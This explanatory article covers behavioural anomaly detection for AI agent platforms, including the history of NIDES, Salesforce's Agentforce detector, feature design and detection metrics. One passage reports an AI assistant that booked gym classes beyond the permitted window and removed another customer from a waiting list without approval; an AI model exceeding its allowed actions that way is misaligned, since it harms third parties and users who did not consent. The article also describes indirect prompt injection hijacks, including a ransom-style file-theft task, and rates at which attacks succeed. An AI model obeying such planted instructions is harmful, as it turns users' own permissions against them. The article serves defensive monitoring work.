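# Distance-based anomaly detection against per-user and per-agent baselines in AI agent platforms

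## AI agents, intrusions and the idea of a behavioural baseline

Distance-based anomaly detection looks for intrusions in a computer system by measuring how far each new activity lies from a baseline, which is a statistical record of normal behaviour. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) acts through other software on a user's behalf. Each of these actions, such as querying a database or sending an e-mail, is a tool call. Organisations build and run agents on a service called an agent platform, where a baseline can describe the past behaviour of one user, one agent or one organisation. The method assumes that whoever takes over an account or an agent will use it differently from before, and that the difference will appear in the record of what the agent did.

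### A session from prompt to result

A session is the series of prompts, tool calls and results that belong to one task or conversation. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that directs patients to the right department of a clinic. In one session, a patient reports ankle pain and psychological discomfort. The agent calls one tool to look up symptom keywords and another to analyse the patient's description. Two further calls lead to orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent recommends both departments.

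Behind this runs a loop. At each step the model receives the objective, the available tools and the history of earlier calls with their results, and it produces the next call. Liu and colleagues write this as

*a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ, *G*, *T*)

where *a*ₜ is the next action, *h*ₜ the history so far, *G* the objective, *T* the set of tools and π the agent's policy, the rule that turns the other three into an action. The result of the call joins the history, and the loop repeats until the model chooses to finish. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, treat the finished session as a sequence of steps. Each step consists of a tool's name, the arguments that the agent passed to it and the observation that came back.

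An execution log records the agent's actions, such as which tools it called, in what order, and how many records it fetched, rather than the text it read or wrote. In the clinic, a gateway between the agent and its tools collects the raw data for this log, so the operator does not need access to the agent's detailed prompts or internal reasoning, which are often confidential.

### Broken rules and misused permissions

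An intruder can attack the platform itself by exploiting a flaw, such as a programming error that lets one customer's agent read another customer's records or a careless setting that gives an agent an administrator's rights. The operator can end such an attack by repairing the flaw.

Misuse of legitimate permissions is harder to prevent. A salesperson's agent is allowed to read every customer account because the salesperson is, and anyone who steers the agent can use that access. That person could be the salesperson, about to leave for a competitor, a thief with the salesperson's password, or a stranger who has never logged in. Government guidance covers both kinds of threat. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly by six national cyber agencies, has separate headings for privilege, design and configuration, and behaviour. CISA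 (2026), one of the two US agencies among the six, lists privilege escalation and emergent behaviours among the new risks.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a press report about an AI assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the gym's booking system permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

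An outside attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in an e-mail, file or website that the agent is likely to read. Security researchers also call this indirect prompt injection. The agent's model receives its developer's trusted instructions and the outside material in one combined input, with no clear boundary between them, so it may carry out the planted instructions as if they were part of its task. A hijacked agent pursues the attacker's goal using its own valid permissions.

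In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how often hijacking succeeds on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking environments from ETH Zurich. Each scenario pairs a user's legitimate task with a malicious task hidden in the data. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks aimed at this model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks that the testers had not used to develop the attacks. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when the attacker could try 25 times.

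That model is now two years old. In a later public competition, more than 400 participants attacked 13 frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that they made over 250,000 attempts and hijacked every model at least once. This doesn't give a hijack rate for ordinary use, and the models differed sharply in how often they failed, but a platform has to plan for some hijacks succeeding.

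### What permission checks and text filters miss

One of CAISI's malicious tasks for the agent was to e-mail the five largest files in the user's cloud drive to an outsider, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send the user a ransom demand. This attack had a low success rate, but its consequences would be much graver than those of a stray e-mail. A permission check compares each call with what the agent is allowed to do. An office assistant is allowed to read files, send mail, and delete files and messages, so every call in the attack could pass. Narrower permissions would limit the damage, but the operator cannot remove access that the agent needs for its ordinary work.

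Text filters, which search prompts, documents or replies for suspicious wording, have a different weakness. In a hijacked session the user's prompt is harmless, and the reply may look harmless too. Users tend to see only an agent's final response, as *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* points out, and an attack can leave no sign there while the harmful actions go ahead. That leaves the planted text, which a filter may recognise if it resembles earlier attacks, but the attacker can reword it. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% was for a model's resistance rather than a filter's, but it gives some idea of how much less effective a defence can become when attackers adapt to it. According to the third-party notes *Agentforce (Salesforce)*, the security team at the software company Salesforce found content moderation insufficient partly because it does not cover the agent's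 actual data queries.

Rewording an attack does not hide it in the execution log because, as Abbasi and colleagues explain, a hijacked agent has to act through its tools. The ransom session would leave a record of large files read, a message to an unfamiliar address and a run of deletions, which would be unusual activity for most office assistants.

### Anomalies, known attacks and the first profiles

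Signature detection, the main alternative, compares activity with patterns of known attacks. It can identify the attack it has found, but it misses any attack without a written pattern. Liu and colleagues similarly object that hand-written rules for agents take a great deal of manual effort and still leave gaps. Anomaly detection requires a description of normal behaviour rather than of the attack.

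The idea goes back to the multi-user computers of the 1980s. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter, begins its timeline in 1980, when James P. Anderson proposed that audit records, a computer's log of its users' actions, could reveal misuse. In 1985 the US Navy funded the research institute SRI to build a prototype of the Intrusion Detection Expert System (IDES), the first system to use both statistics and rules. Dorothy Denning set out the general scheme in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, a 1986 conference paper that became a journal article in 1987. In her model, the system keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, matches each new audit record to that user's profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies.

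SRI's next system, NIDES, developed this idea into working statistics. SRI International's *Next-Generation Intrusion-Detection Expert System (NIDES)* describes a set of rules for known attacks, a statistical component with a profile for each user, and a component that screens the alarms from both. *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) gives the fullest account of the statistics. NIDES kept profiles of "subjects", which could be users, groups, remote computers or the whole system. Each profile stored frequencies, means and covariances instead of the full history, and older data lost half its weight every 30 days under SRI's recommended setting.

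NIDES converted each aspect of behaviour, such as files accessed or processor time, into a number *S* that grows with rarity. Javitz and Valdes give the example of a measure that counts the audit records arriving within a short period. Suppose that in the past the count fell between 0 and 10 only 1% of the time, and between 20 and 40, the commonest range, 35% of the time. NIDES treats the rarity of a range as the tail probability of a normal distribution, which gives an *S* of about 2.6 for a count in the first range and 0 for a count in the second. An unusually quiet spell therefore counts as abnormal just as a burst of activity does. The overall score averages the squares of all *n* measures:

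*T*² = (*S*₁² + *S*₂² + … + *S*ₙ²) / *n*

Several mildly unusual measures can together raise this score, even if none would attract notice alone. The formula does not account for correlations among the measures. Javitz and Valdes acknowledged this omission and proposed a second statistic to correct it.

Javitz and Valdes were explicit that a warning flag means only that a user is behaving unusually, which does not establish an intrusion. A user who opens directories for the first time sets off a warning, even if authorised to open them. The statistical component can also miss violations. A user who routinely exploits an operating system flaw to gain full control of the machine does not look anomalous, because the violation has become part of that user's normal behaviour. For these reasons, SRI intended the statistical component as a last resort, after passwords and other safeguards and the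 rules for known attacks.

Agents can also produce anomalies when no attacker is involved. In the clinic, a faulty tool might match a cough to psychiatry. Detection also depends on what the detector measures. Liu and colleagues describe a session in which the agent calls its tools in a familiar order but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. A detector whose baseline held only the number and order of calls would miss this error.

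Commercial security products later adopted the approach as user behaviour analytics. In 2015 the research firm Gartner coined the term "user and entity behaviour analytics", where the entities include devices, applications and servers. In an example from Salesforce, an employee's account set off several alerts when it moved from lists of her own records to lists of all records, opened types of record it had never opened before and sent more requests per minute than usual. The cause could have been a thief with her password, or she could have taken over the customers of a colleague who had left.

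### A second actor between the person and the data

When a person opens records directly, the account's log shows the actions of that person or of whoever has stolen the account. An agent platform puts a second actor between the person and the data. If an agent suddenly reads 5,000 customer records, the user may have asked for them, a planted instruction may have caused the agent to read them, or the agent's builder may have changed the agent the night before. Liu and colleagues trace anomalies to two sources, the user's instructions and the responses of tools, but the log of a single call may not show which one caused the anomaly.

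Separate baselines for users and agents can suggest which of the two an analyst should check first. If a user who normally needs ten records requests 5,000 from an agent that regularly handles requests of that size for others, the session departs from the user's baseline but fits the agent's. The analyst would therefore first check the user or the user's account. If an agent that has never written to an outside address begins to do so, the session departs from the agent's baseline, whoever the user is. Neither pattern proves the cause, and a hijack that stays within the usual range of both the user and the agent would go undetected.

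Software was profiled before AI agents existed. Anderson, Lunt and colleagues (1995) adapted the NIDES statistics from people to programs. But an LLM agent behaves less regularly than most programs. CAISI notes that the same agent can produce different results when a user gives it the same task twice, and the clinic's agent may properly consult psychiatry before orthopaedics. The baseline has to allow for this variation without becoming so wide that it includes intrusions.

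Salesforce runs a detector of this type on its own agent platform. Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) report in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* that it raises fewer than 30 alerts from 1.8 million prompts a day. Analysts welcome a low number of alerts, but that number doesn't by itself show that a detector works well, since a detector that never raised an alert would have an even lower one.

### How to count hits and false alarms

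A detector gives each session an anomaly score and raises an alert when the score reaches a chosen threshold. The table shows an invented result for 1,000 sessions.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intrusions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All sessions | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of sessions that are intrusions, here 2% (20 of 1,000). Recall is the share of intrusions that raise an alert, here 80% (16 of 20). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise an alert, here 5% (49 of 980). Precision is the share of alerts that are intrusions, here about 25% (16 of 65). About three in four alerts are false even though only 5% of harmless sessions raise one, and precision would be even lower if intrusions were rarer.

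Each of these figures depends on what is being counted. Abbasi and colleagues study detectors that score a session after it has ended, so their recall is the share of hijacks found afterwards and doesn't measure harm prevented. The NIDES false-positive rate is calculated per audit record. Javitz and Valdes also considered the chance that a normal user would set off an alarm during an average day. Multiplying that chance by the number of users gives a closer measure of the work that false alarms cause.

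Recall is the hardest figure to obtain because it requires known intrusions. As a substitute, Javitz and Valdes ran one user's harmless records through another user's profile and counted how many exceeded the threshold. This imitates a stolen account fairly well, but it is less like a hijacked agent, which may do most of its usual work and add a few calls for the attacker.

The alert budget is the number of alerts, or of false alerts, that analysts can examine in a day. Javitz and Valdes suggested that a security officer might choose to be notified only at alert levels that average three false alerts a day. If the 1,000 sessions in the table were one day's traffic, the 49 false alerts would be about 16 times that budget. To stay within it, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.3%. Raising the threshold enough to do this would probably also cause the detector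 to miss some of the 16 intrusions it now catches.

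## A deployed example: screening Salesforce's customer-built agents

Salesforce's customers build their own agents on its Agentforce platform, which the company also uses internally. On 4 March 2026, Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang of Salesforce's security operations centre explained how they search Agentforce traffic for misused agents. They spoke at [un]prompted, a San Francisco conference for security practitioners. Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026* lists them as lead and staff security data scientist and links to the recording.

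Their account gives little technical detail. The organisers allowed 20 minutes for a talk and 10 for questions, according to [un]prompted's *Call for Speakers* (2025). The fullest written version is a third party's summary of a transcript, and it appears to get Huang's surname wrong. The figures are Salesforce's own, and the published accounts mention no independent check of them.

Customers write their own logic for their agents, so no two agents behave alike and no single list of rules can define correct behaviour for all of them. Salesforce also treats prompts as customers' data and does not inspect them, so the detector works from execution logs. Rittinghouse and Huang designed it mainly to catch the misuse of valid permissions, which is a newer and harder problem than attacks on flaws in the platform.

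### The daily alert rate

The team monitors 55,000 organisations. On a typical day, more than 12,000 agents are active and the platform receives about 1.8 million prompts. The detector raises fewer than 30 alerts a day, or at most about one for every 60,000 prompts. If each alert concerned a different agent, about one active agent in 400 would be flagged each day.

The detector scores sessions, however, and a session may contain several prompts. Salesforce has not given the number of sessions. If the average session had five prompts, there would be 360,000 sessions a day and one alert for every 12,000 of them.

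The 60,000 to 1 figure only compares traffic with alerts, although the third-party summary presents it as a signal-to-noise ratio. Calculating a signal-to-noise ratio would require knowing how many alerts turned out to be intrusions. Neither that number nor the detector's precision is public. In March the team was still working with colleagues to judge past alerts and feed the verdicts back into the system.

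The alert count limits how many false alarms there could have been. Even if all 30 alerts were false, fewer than 0.002% of prompts would have led to one, and a small team could examine 30 alerts a day. But the count isn't enough to calculate recall, which also depends on how many intrusions were missed. Suppose that 20 of the 30 alerts were real. Recall would be 80% if there had been 25 intrusions that day, but 1% if there had been 2,000.

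The total is also partly a choice. Rittinghouse and Huang recommend simulating the results of different sets of features and adjusting the detection logic until it yields the desired volume of alerts. The figure of 30 therefore shows that an operator can limit alerts to a chosen number on a platform of this size. The team has published no evidence on whether those were the right 30 sessions to flag.

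### From the log to an explained alert

The first obstacle was that Salesforce's early engineering logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it. Without that link, an analyst cannot tell a heavy user from a hijacked agent. The speakers advise working with engineers early so that every event records the user, the agent and the action in fixed fields rather than in a free-text debugging message.

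The system uses these events to compute a small set of behavioural features for each session. They cover how often the agent queries the database, what share of the available data it reads, how rarely agents access the fields involved, and whether Salesforce has marked those fields as personal data.

The system then compares the session with separate baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation, which it updates daily. It measures how far the session is from normal in standard deviations, which describe how much a quantity usually varies around its average.

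User baselines were already common in security products, but the agent baseline is new. According to Rittinghouse and Huang, adding the agent baseline produces substantially fewer false positives than user baselines alone, because an agent's custom logic limits it to a narrower range of behaviour than a person's. They gave no figures. The claim is plausible for an agent that does one job, such as looking up orders, but it may not hold for a general office assistant whose work changes with every request.

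Organisation baselines may be based on little data for many customers. If about 12,000 agents are active on a given day and each belongs to one organisation, more than three-quarters of the 55,000 organisations have no active agent that day.

The system combines the deviations from the three baselines into a priority for the alert, because any one baseline may be noisy but a harmless session is unlikely to depart from all three by chance. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a page of third-party notes that draws on the talk, makes the stronger claim that such a session is "statistically near-impossible by chance". That would be close to true if the three comparisons were independent. If each baseline flagged 1% of harmless sessions, all three would then flag only one in a million.

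But all three comparisons use the same session, so their false alarms can coincide. When a sales manager asks an agent for the company's first complete export of customer records, the number of records may be far above normal for the manager, the agent and the company, even though no attacker is involved. If the three baselines always flagged the same harmless sessions, the combined rate would still be 1%. The real rate lies between these extremes, and only measurements on the platform could establish it.

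The team chose a simple distance-based method to score the deviations because people have to understand the alerts, and accepted that a more complex algorithm might have been more accurate. Each alert goes as a structured record to a second AI agent, which explains in plain English why the session was unusual. Customers can read this explanation too, and investigators can follow it without a background in security or data science. The speakers think an LLM can accurately explain a simple distance, but not the output of a deep neural network.

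Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide to examining user account logs rather than Agentforce logs, shows how easy such a score is to explain. In its invented example, an employee's account reads an average of 99 rows of data a day, with a standard deviation of about 36. One day it reads 4,151 rows, which is about 111 standard deviations above the average. Those figures are enough to explain the score. The guide also recommends simple models where possible, because analysts can recognise a false positive more easily when they can see its cause.

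Even with a clear explanation, an investigator has to find out who wanted the records and why. Salesforce has not published a comparison with a more complex detector, so we don't know how much accuracy it gave up for explainability.

The exact formula is also unpublished, and "distance-based" could describe several calculations. The team might add up the deviations of the separate features, square them first so that large ones count for more, or correct for features that usually rise together. The same sessions could rank differently depending on the method, so an outsider cannot reproduce the detector from the talk.

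### Delay and warm-up

The pipeline, which the summary describes as a pilot, runs in batches. It builds baselines overnight and scores sessions against the previous day's baselines, so an alert arrives 12 to 24 hours after the activity. If a hijacked agent sends a customer list to an outsider at noon, the data is gone long before anyone investigates. The alert can still help stop an intruder who plans to return, and it shows the customer what was lost.

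Salesforce's older anomaly alerts for user accounts are also delayed. Some take hours because the company first has to move the raw logs to a central system and compare them with each account's history. To block activity immediately, Salesforce advises customers to rely on fixed rules, such as a limit on how much data one request may return.

Rittinghouse and Huang want to close this gap on Agentforce. They plan to keep the baselines in a high-speed cache and score each session while it is still running. If a session crossed a threshold they call "statistically impossible", the system would end the session, revoke the access token that lets the agent reach the data, or lock the agent, without waiting for an analyst. They argue that content moderation often detects malicious intent but is not reliable enough to justify automatic blocking, and they expect behavioural scores to provide the missing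 confidence.

The sales manager's export shows the risk in this plan. A legitimate session can lie further from its baseline than any before it, and locking it automatically would interrupt a customer's business. Before any customer receives automatic containment, the team intends to run a purple-team exercise, in which attackers stage intrusions in a controlled environment and defenders work with them to tune the detector until it catches the intrusions. This could produce the system's first recall figure. The figure would be too favourable if it counted only attacks used for tuning, so a fair test would need to hold some attacks back.

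New agents need separate treatment because they have no history to compare with. Rittinghouse and Huang expect more false alerts during roughly the first 14 days after an agent is created. They recommend that a security team write this warm-up period into its procedures and mark the alerts it produces. Otherwise analysts will tire of the false alarms and stop trusting the detector. The 14 days are one company's rule of thumb, and *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* notes that no published study has established the best warm-up length for different kinds of agents. It is unclear whether the daily total of fewer than 30 alerts includes those about new agents.

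### Two abandoned designs

The team built a calculator that scored the complexity of each database query, assuming a thief would need elaborate queries to extract data. But on an agent platform, the agent writes the queries, so the score reflected how a customer had designed the agent more than what anyone intended to do with it. An agent that compiles quarterly reports might write complicated queries every day, while a hijacked agent could copy a whole table of customers with a simple one. The team dropped the calculator. Counting how often a session invoked the agent's functions and how often it accessed sensitive data gave better signals with much less engineering work.

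The other abandoned design, used in the first version of the model, gathered context about each query by joining several tables of metadata, which means matching up their rows through a shared identifier. Such joins take a lot of computation when the tables are large. The team rebuilt the model to use a single table, and retraining then took a third of the time. Faster retraining helps because the system refreshes its baselines every night, and it should also help with the plan to score sessions as they run. Salesforce has not reported whether the detector missed more intrusions or raised more false alerts without the context from the other tables.

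After these experiences, the speakers recommended starting with a list of candidate features, measuring how much each one helps to predict abuse, and keeping the smallest set that works. They likened this to principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many correlated variables into a few. The comparison is loose because principal component analysis finds the combinations of variables that vary most across the data, which may not be the ones that separate abuse from ordinary work. The team would need examples of abuse, real or staged, to measure how well a feature predicts it, but the published accounts do not identify the examples it used.

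### Huang's clustering of agents

Two months later, Huang presented a related proof of concept at Machine Learning Week. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026), she used more than 30 behavioural features to look for agents that differed markedly from the rest. Some features described data access and the internet addresses requests came from. Others counted keywords in queries in SOQL, Salesforce's query language. She also used the platform's content moderation, which scores text for toxicity and signs of prompt injection.

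Huang grouped the agents with k-means clustering, a standard method that sorts items into *k* groups, where the analyst chooses *k*. Each agent becomes a point whose coordinates are its features. The algorithm places *k* centres among the points and assigns each agent to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its agents and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In doing so it tries to make this sum as small as possible:

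∑ᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ‖²

Here *x*ᵢ is the list of features for agent *i*, *m*ᵢ is the centre of that agent's group, and the double bars denote the straight-line distance between them.

K-means puts every agent into a group, however odd the agent, so the analyst needs a further rule to pick out suspicious ones, such as flagging agents far from their group's centre or examining very small groups. The talk's abstract does not include the rule Huang used. Unless the analyst rescales the features first, one with values in the thousands will outweigh a share between 0 and 1 in the distance calculation.

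The detector from March checks whether a session is unusual for a particular user, agent or organisation. Clustering compares agents with one another, which may reveal problems that don't show up when an agent is compared only with its own history. For example, a customer might accidentally give a sales agent access to payroll data on its first day, and the agent might then read that data every day. This will soon look normal against the agent's own baseline, but the agent may still stand out from other sales agents. Huang therefore presented the method as an early warning of excessive permissions as well as of misuse.

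The drawback is that a legitimate agent with an unusual job will also stand out for as long as it does that job. There may be many such agents on a platform where every customer builds its own. Huang also planned to compare the profiles of agents with those of human users and to discuss gaps in the logs that make actions hard to attribute. Her abstract includes no results, such as how many agents she examined, how many stood out, or how many of those had a real problem.

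## From execution logs to behavioural features

A detector can use only what the execution log contains, and Salesforce's first logs did not identify the user or the agent behind each event. For example, a hypothetical company has an invoice agent that checks suppliers' invoices against purchase orders and answers questions from the finance staff. One morning two employees, u17 and u42, use it at the same time.

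| Time | Organisation | User | Agent | Session | Tool | Target | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 09:02:11 | org3 | u17 | invoice | s1 | database query | purchase orders | 4 records |
| 09:02:13 | org3 | u42 | invoice | s2 | database query | supplier bank details | 2,000 records |
| 09:02:14 | org3 | u17 | invoice | s1 | database query | invoices | 3 records |
| 09:02:16 | org3 | u42 | invoice | s2 | send e-mail | outside address | 1 message |

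### What each event must record

With all eight columns, an analyst can see that in session s2, an agent working for u42 read 2,000 bank details and sent an e-mail outside the company three seconds later. That doesn't prove u42 wanted the data, but the analyst knows which session and which account to examine.

Suppose instead that the agent signs in to the database and the mail server with its own account, so their logs identify only the agent. Without the user and session columns, the four events look like one continuous task. Login records don't help, because both employees were signed in at 09:02. Nobody can tell which employee the agent was serving when it read the bank details, so the system cannot assign the 2,000 records to either user's baseline. The platform has to attach the user and session identifiers when it makes the call, because no later analysis can recover them.

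The log also needs the organisation column, because two customers may each have an agent called "invoice". Without the target and volume columns, the first two queries would look identical. The time column gives the order and pace of the calls.

*BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) describes a monitoring platform that stores a session as a tree of linked events. These include model calls, tool calls and their results, websites visited, actions blocked under a policy, and the outcome. The links are essential when one agent passes work to another. If the invoice agent read the bank details and a separate mail agent sent them, a log without the link would contain two sessions that might each look ordinary.

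### A proposed event format

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent events, so that products from different companies could analyse the same logs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is an individual submission and not a standard. The IETF's page for the April 2026 version lists no route to publication, and the August version expires in February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

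Each event has ten mandatory fields, including the time, the event type, identifiers for the agent and the environment that runs it, and a "payload" of details. In Sharif's example of a payment, the payload contains the tool's name, the payment method, the recipient, the amount and the outcome.

Two further fields help reveal tampering with the log: a running number for each agent's events and a hash of the previous event. The hash is a short code computed from the event's contents, and it changes if anyone alters them. If an intruder deletes an event, the numbering skips and the hash stored in the next event no longer matches the event before it. The running number also preserves the order of calls made within the same second, because the time field records only whole seconds.

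The mandatory fields do not include user, organisation or session, so an operator could follow the format exactly and still be unable to tell one user's work from another's. The payload can hold all three, and an operator who wants separate baselines for users and organisations would have to add them.

### Volume, breadth and sensitivity

Volume features count a session's calls, the records it reads or the messages it sends. A thief who exports the supplier list raises the number of records read, but so does an auditor at the end of the year. The numbers of calls and records can change independently, since one query can return a whole table. Both are easier to interpret than query complexity, which Salesforce tried and abandoned. Volume features do little to detect a thief who wants one valuable record, or one who spreads an export over 50 sessions, though daily or weekly totals can help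 in the second case.

Breadth is the number of different tables, tools or recipients in a session. Intruders who don't know where the valuable data is will look around, but new employees do the same. Breadth also tends to grow with session length, so it helps to divide the number of tables by the number of calls.

Activity can also become suspiciously narrow. Sharif's baselines include the concentration of payments among recipients, for which the draft suggests the Herfindahl index:

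*H* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of payments that goes to recipient *i*. Four recipients with equal shares give an index of 0.25, and a single recipient gives 1. Repeated payments to a thief's account raise the index, but legitimate instalments to one builder can also raise it.

Sensitivity features count how often a session touches data that the organisation has labelled as confidential or personal. NabaOS, a system that runs agents, assigns high severity to files containing login credentials and low severity to ordinary user documents, according to its *Anomaly Detection* documentation. Reading supplier bank details would raise the invoice agent's count whether the agent read them for a thief or for an employee preparing the monthly payments. The count also depends on accurate labels, so it misses an account number typed into an unlabelled free-text notes column.

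### Rare targets and new ones

Rarity depends on how seldom the agent has used a target before. If a share *p* of its past accesses went to a particular table, the rarity of another access to that table is

*r* = −log₂ *p*

Each halving of the past frequency adds one to *r*. A table that received half of all accesses has a rarity of 1, and a table that received one in 1,024 has a rarity of 10. A hijacked agent that opens a table outside its usual work raises *r*. Preparing an annual tax return may also raise it, because the task needs tables that nobody has opened for a year. Rarity differs from sensitivity, since a list of public holidays may be rarely opened but harmless, while a payments agent reads bank details every day.

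A session usually has many accesses, so the designer must decide how to combine their rarity scores. Suppose a session opens the common table 20 times and the rare one once. The average score is only about 1.4, because the ordinary accesses dilute the rare one. The sum is 30, the same as for 30 accesses to the common table. The maximum is 10 regardless of the number of ordinary accesses, so it helps detect a hijacked agent that does its normal job and adds one rare call. However, a long harmless session is more likely than a short one to include a rare access.

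A table that the agent has never opened has a past frequency of zero, which would make its rarity infinite. A standard remedy is to add one to every count:

*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*N* + *K* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of past accesses to this table, *N* is the number of accesses to all tables, and *K* is the number of tables seen so far. The last 1 in the denominator reserves some probability for tables not yet seen. For an agent with 1,000 past accesses to 23 tables, a new table has a probability of 1/1,024 and a rarity of 10. For an agent with eight past accesses to seven tables, the probability is 1/16 and the rarity is only 4, because the agent has little history.

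Some systems record novelty separately. NabaOS treats the first use of a tool as a low-severity anomaly and the first contact with an internet domain as a medium-severity one. This ranking makes sense for an agent that seldom leaves its company's own systems, because a builder normally adds new tools on purpose, while contact with an unfamiliar domain may mean that data is being stolen. It suits a web-browsing research agent less well, because such an agent contacts new domains all day. Abbasi and colleagues found that detectors trained on labelled examples need special preparation for unfamiliar tools, which can otherwise distort their scores.

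A familiar target can also look new because of its formatting. Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, tested a check that compared payment details with a list of approved values. One model sometimes put spaces in bank account numbers, which broke the exact match and let attacks through. If a log stored both versions of a number, the platform would count one account as two, so it should convert targets to a standard form before counting them.

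### Mix, order and timing

The mix of tools is the share of a session's calls that goes to each tool. One way to compare it with the usual mix is

*D* = ½ ∑ᵢ |*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|

where *p*ᵢ is the usual share of tool *i* and *q*ᵢ is its share in this session. *D* is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no tools in common. The formula works equally well for categories of events. In an invented attack in Sharif's draft, a planted prompt makes an online shop's agent send repeated payments of $5,000 to a new recipient. Payments normally account for 40% of its events but make up all of this burst, so *D* is 0.6. An employee who had already checked a batch of invoices and only wanted the agent to pay them could cause the same shift. The mix also means little in very short sessions, since a session with one call always gives 100% to one tool.

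The order of tool calls can distinguish sessions that use the same mix of tools. An agent that reads bank details and then e-mails an outsider may be leaking them. If it e-mails a supplier first and then reads the details to check the reply, the e-mail cannot contain anything from that read. A detector can count how often one tool follows another to measure how rare each pair is. But 20 tools form 400 ordered pairs, so many harmless pairs will have no history. Rassul and Rashid include a coarser feature that records whether the agent gathered data before changing or sending something. This feature would also flag an agent whose job is to look up balances and e-mail statements.

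Unusual sequences may have a technical cause. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a method that finds agents stuck in loops without making progress by checking for repeated calls with similar content. An intrusion detector could flag the same loops.

Timing features include the number of events per minute, the hour and the day of the week. The hijacked shop agent in Sharif's example produces 15 events in 30 seconds, or 30 a minute, compared with a normal rate of eight. A faster model or a backlog of invoices on a Monday morning could also raise the rate. The hour is more informative about people than about agents, which often run scheduled jobs at night. Even so, a person active at an unusual hour may be travelling.

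The hour also needs conversion, because 23:00 and 01:00 are two hours apart but differ by 22 as numbers. The detector places the hour *h* on a circle by replacing it with two features, cos(2π*h*/24) and sin(2π*h*/24), which have similar values just before and just after midnight.

### Logarithms for skewed counts

Most sessions read a few dozen records, but a handful read thousands, so an average describes these counts badly. If an agent's last five sessions read 16, 32, 32, 64 and 1,024 records, the average is about 234, although four of the five read 64 or fewer.

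Taking logarithms reduces the influence of the large session. In base 2 the five counts become 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10. Their average is 6, which corresponds to 64 records. This is still above the typical session, but much closer to it than the average of the raw counts. Every doubling adds one on this scale, so 16 and 64 records are equally far from 32. Logarithms also suit the payments of Sharif's shop agent, which cluster around $40. These payments follow a log-normal distribution, so their logarithms have the symmetrical bell shape of a normal distribution.

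Zero has no logarithm, so analysts commonly use log₂(1 + *x*) for counts that can be zero. This turns counts of 0, 1 and 3 into 0, 1 and 2. The transformation helps less when nearly every session has a count of zero, as may happen when counting reads of confidential fields. A yes-or-no feature for whether the session read any confidential field is then clearer.

The transform has a drawback for security. An increase from 1,000 to 2,000 records raises the feature by the same amount as an increase from ten to 20, although it exposes the data of 1,000 more people instead of ten. An operator concerned about the size of a possible leak can also keep a fixed limit on the raw count.

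### Counting actions or reading content

All the features so far use counts, times and the names of tools and targets. A detector could also read the arguments an agent passes to a tool, such as an e-mail address or an amount, or the full text of prompts, documents and replies. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* similarly distinguishes detection that uses signals derived from the record from monitoring that keeps the fuller content, often with another LLM as the judge.

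Content can reveal attacks that leave the counts unchanged. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested both approaches on RAS-Eval, a benchmark of agent sessions in which the attacks mostly alter a tool's inputs or outputs. The results are in AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A detector that used tool names, a hash of the arguments and the length of the responses reached 0.64. When it instead used numerical representations of the meaning of the arguments and responses, it reached 0.917. A simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975 with the same kind of content.

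This gap doesn't show that behavioural features in general are weak. Zavrak's content-free detector had no information on how many records the agent read, how sensitive they were or what that agent normally did. The content detectors may also have had an unfair advantage. The harmless sessions came from eight different models and the attacked sessions from only one, so the detectors could have learned that model's writing style, a possibility Zavrak acknowledges. Even with access to content, the 0.917 detector found only about 37% of attacks that changed just an argument, such as one file path, in one test run, compared with 87% of those that changed both arguments and responses.

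Abbasi and colleagues found a more obvious shortcut in AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic sessions. Ten behavioural features that did not name any tools gave an AUROC of 0.830, adding counts of each tool raised it to 0.879, and a detector that read the full text reached 0.999. But the text contained traces of how the benchmark's creators had generated it, which a real intruder would not leave. For example, the token "2026" occurred in 74% of the benign training sessions and only 5% of the attacked ones.

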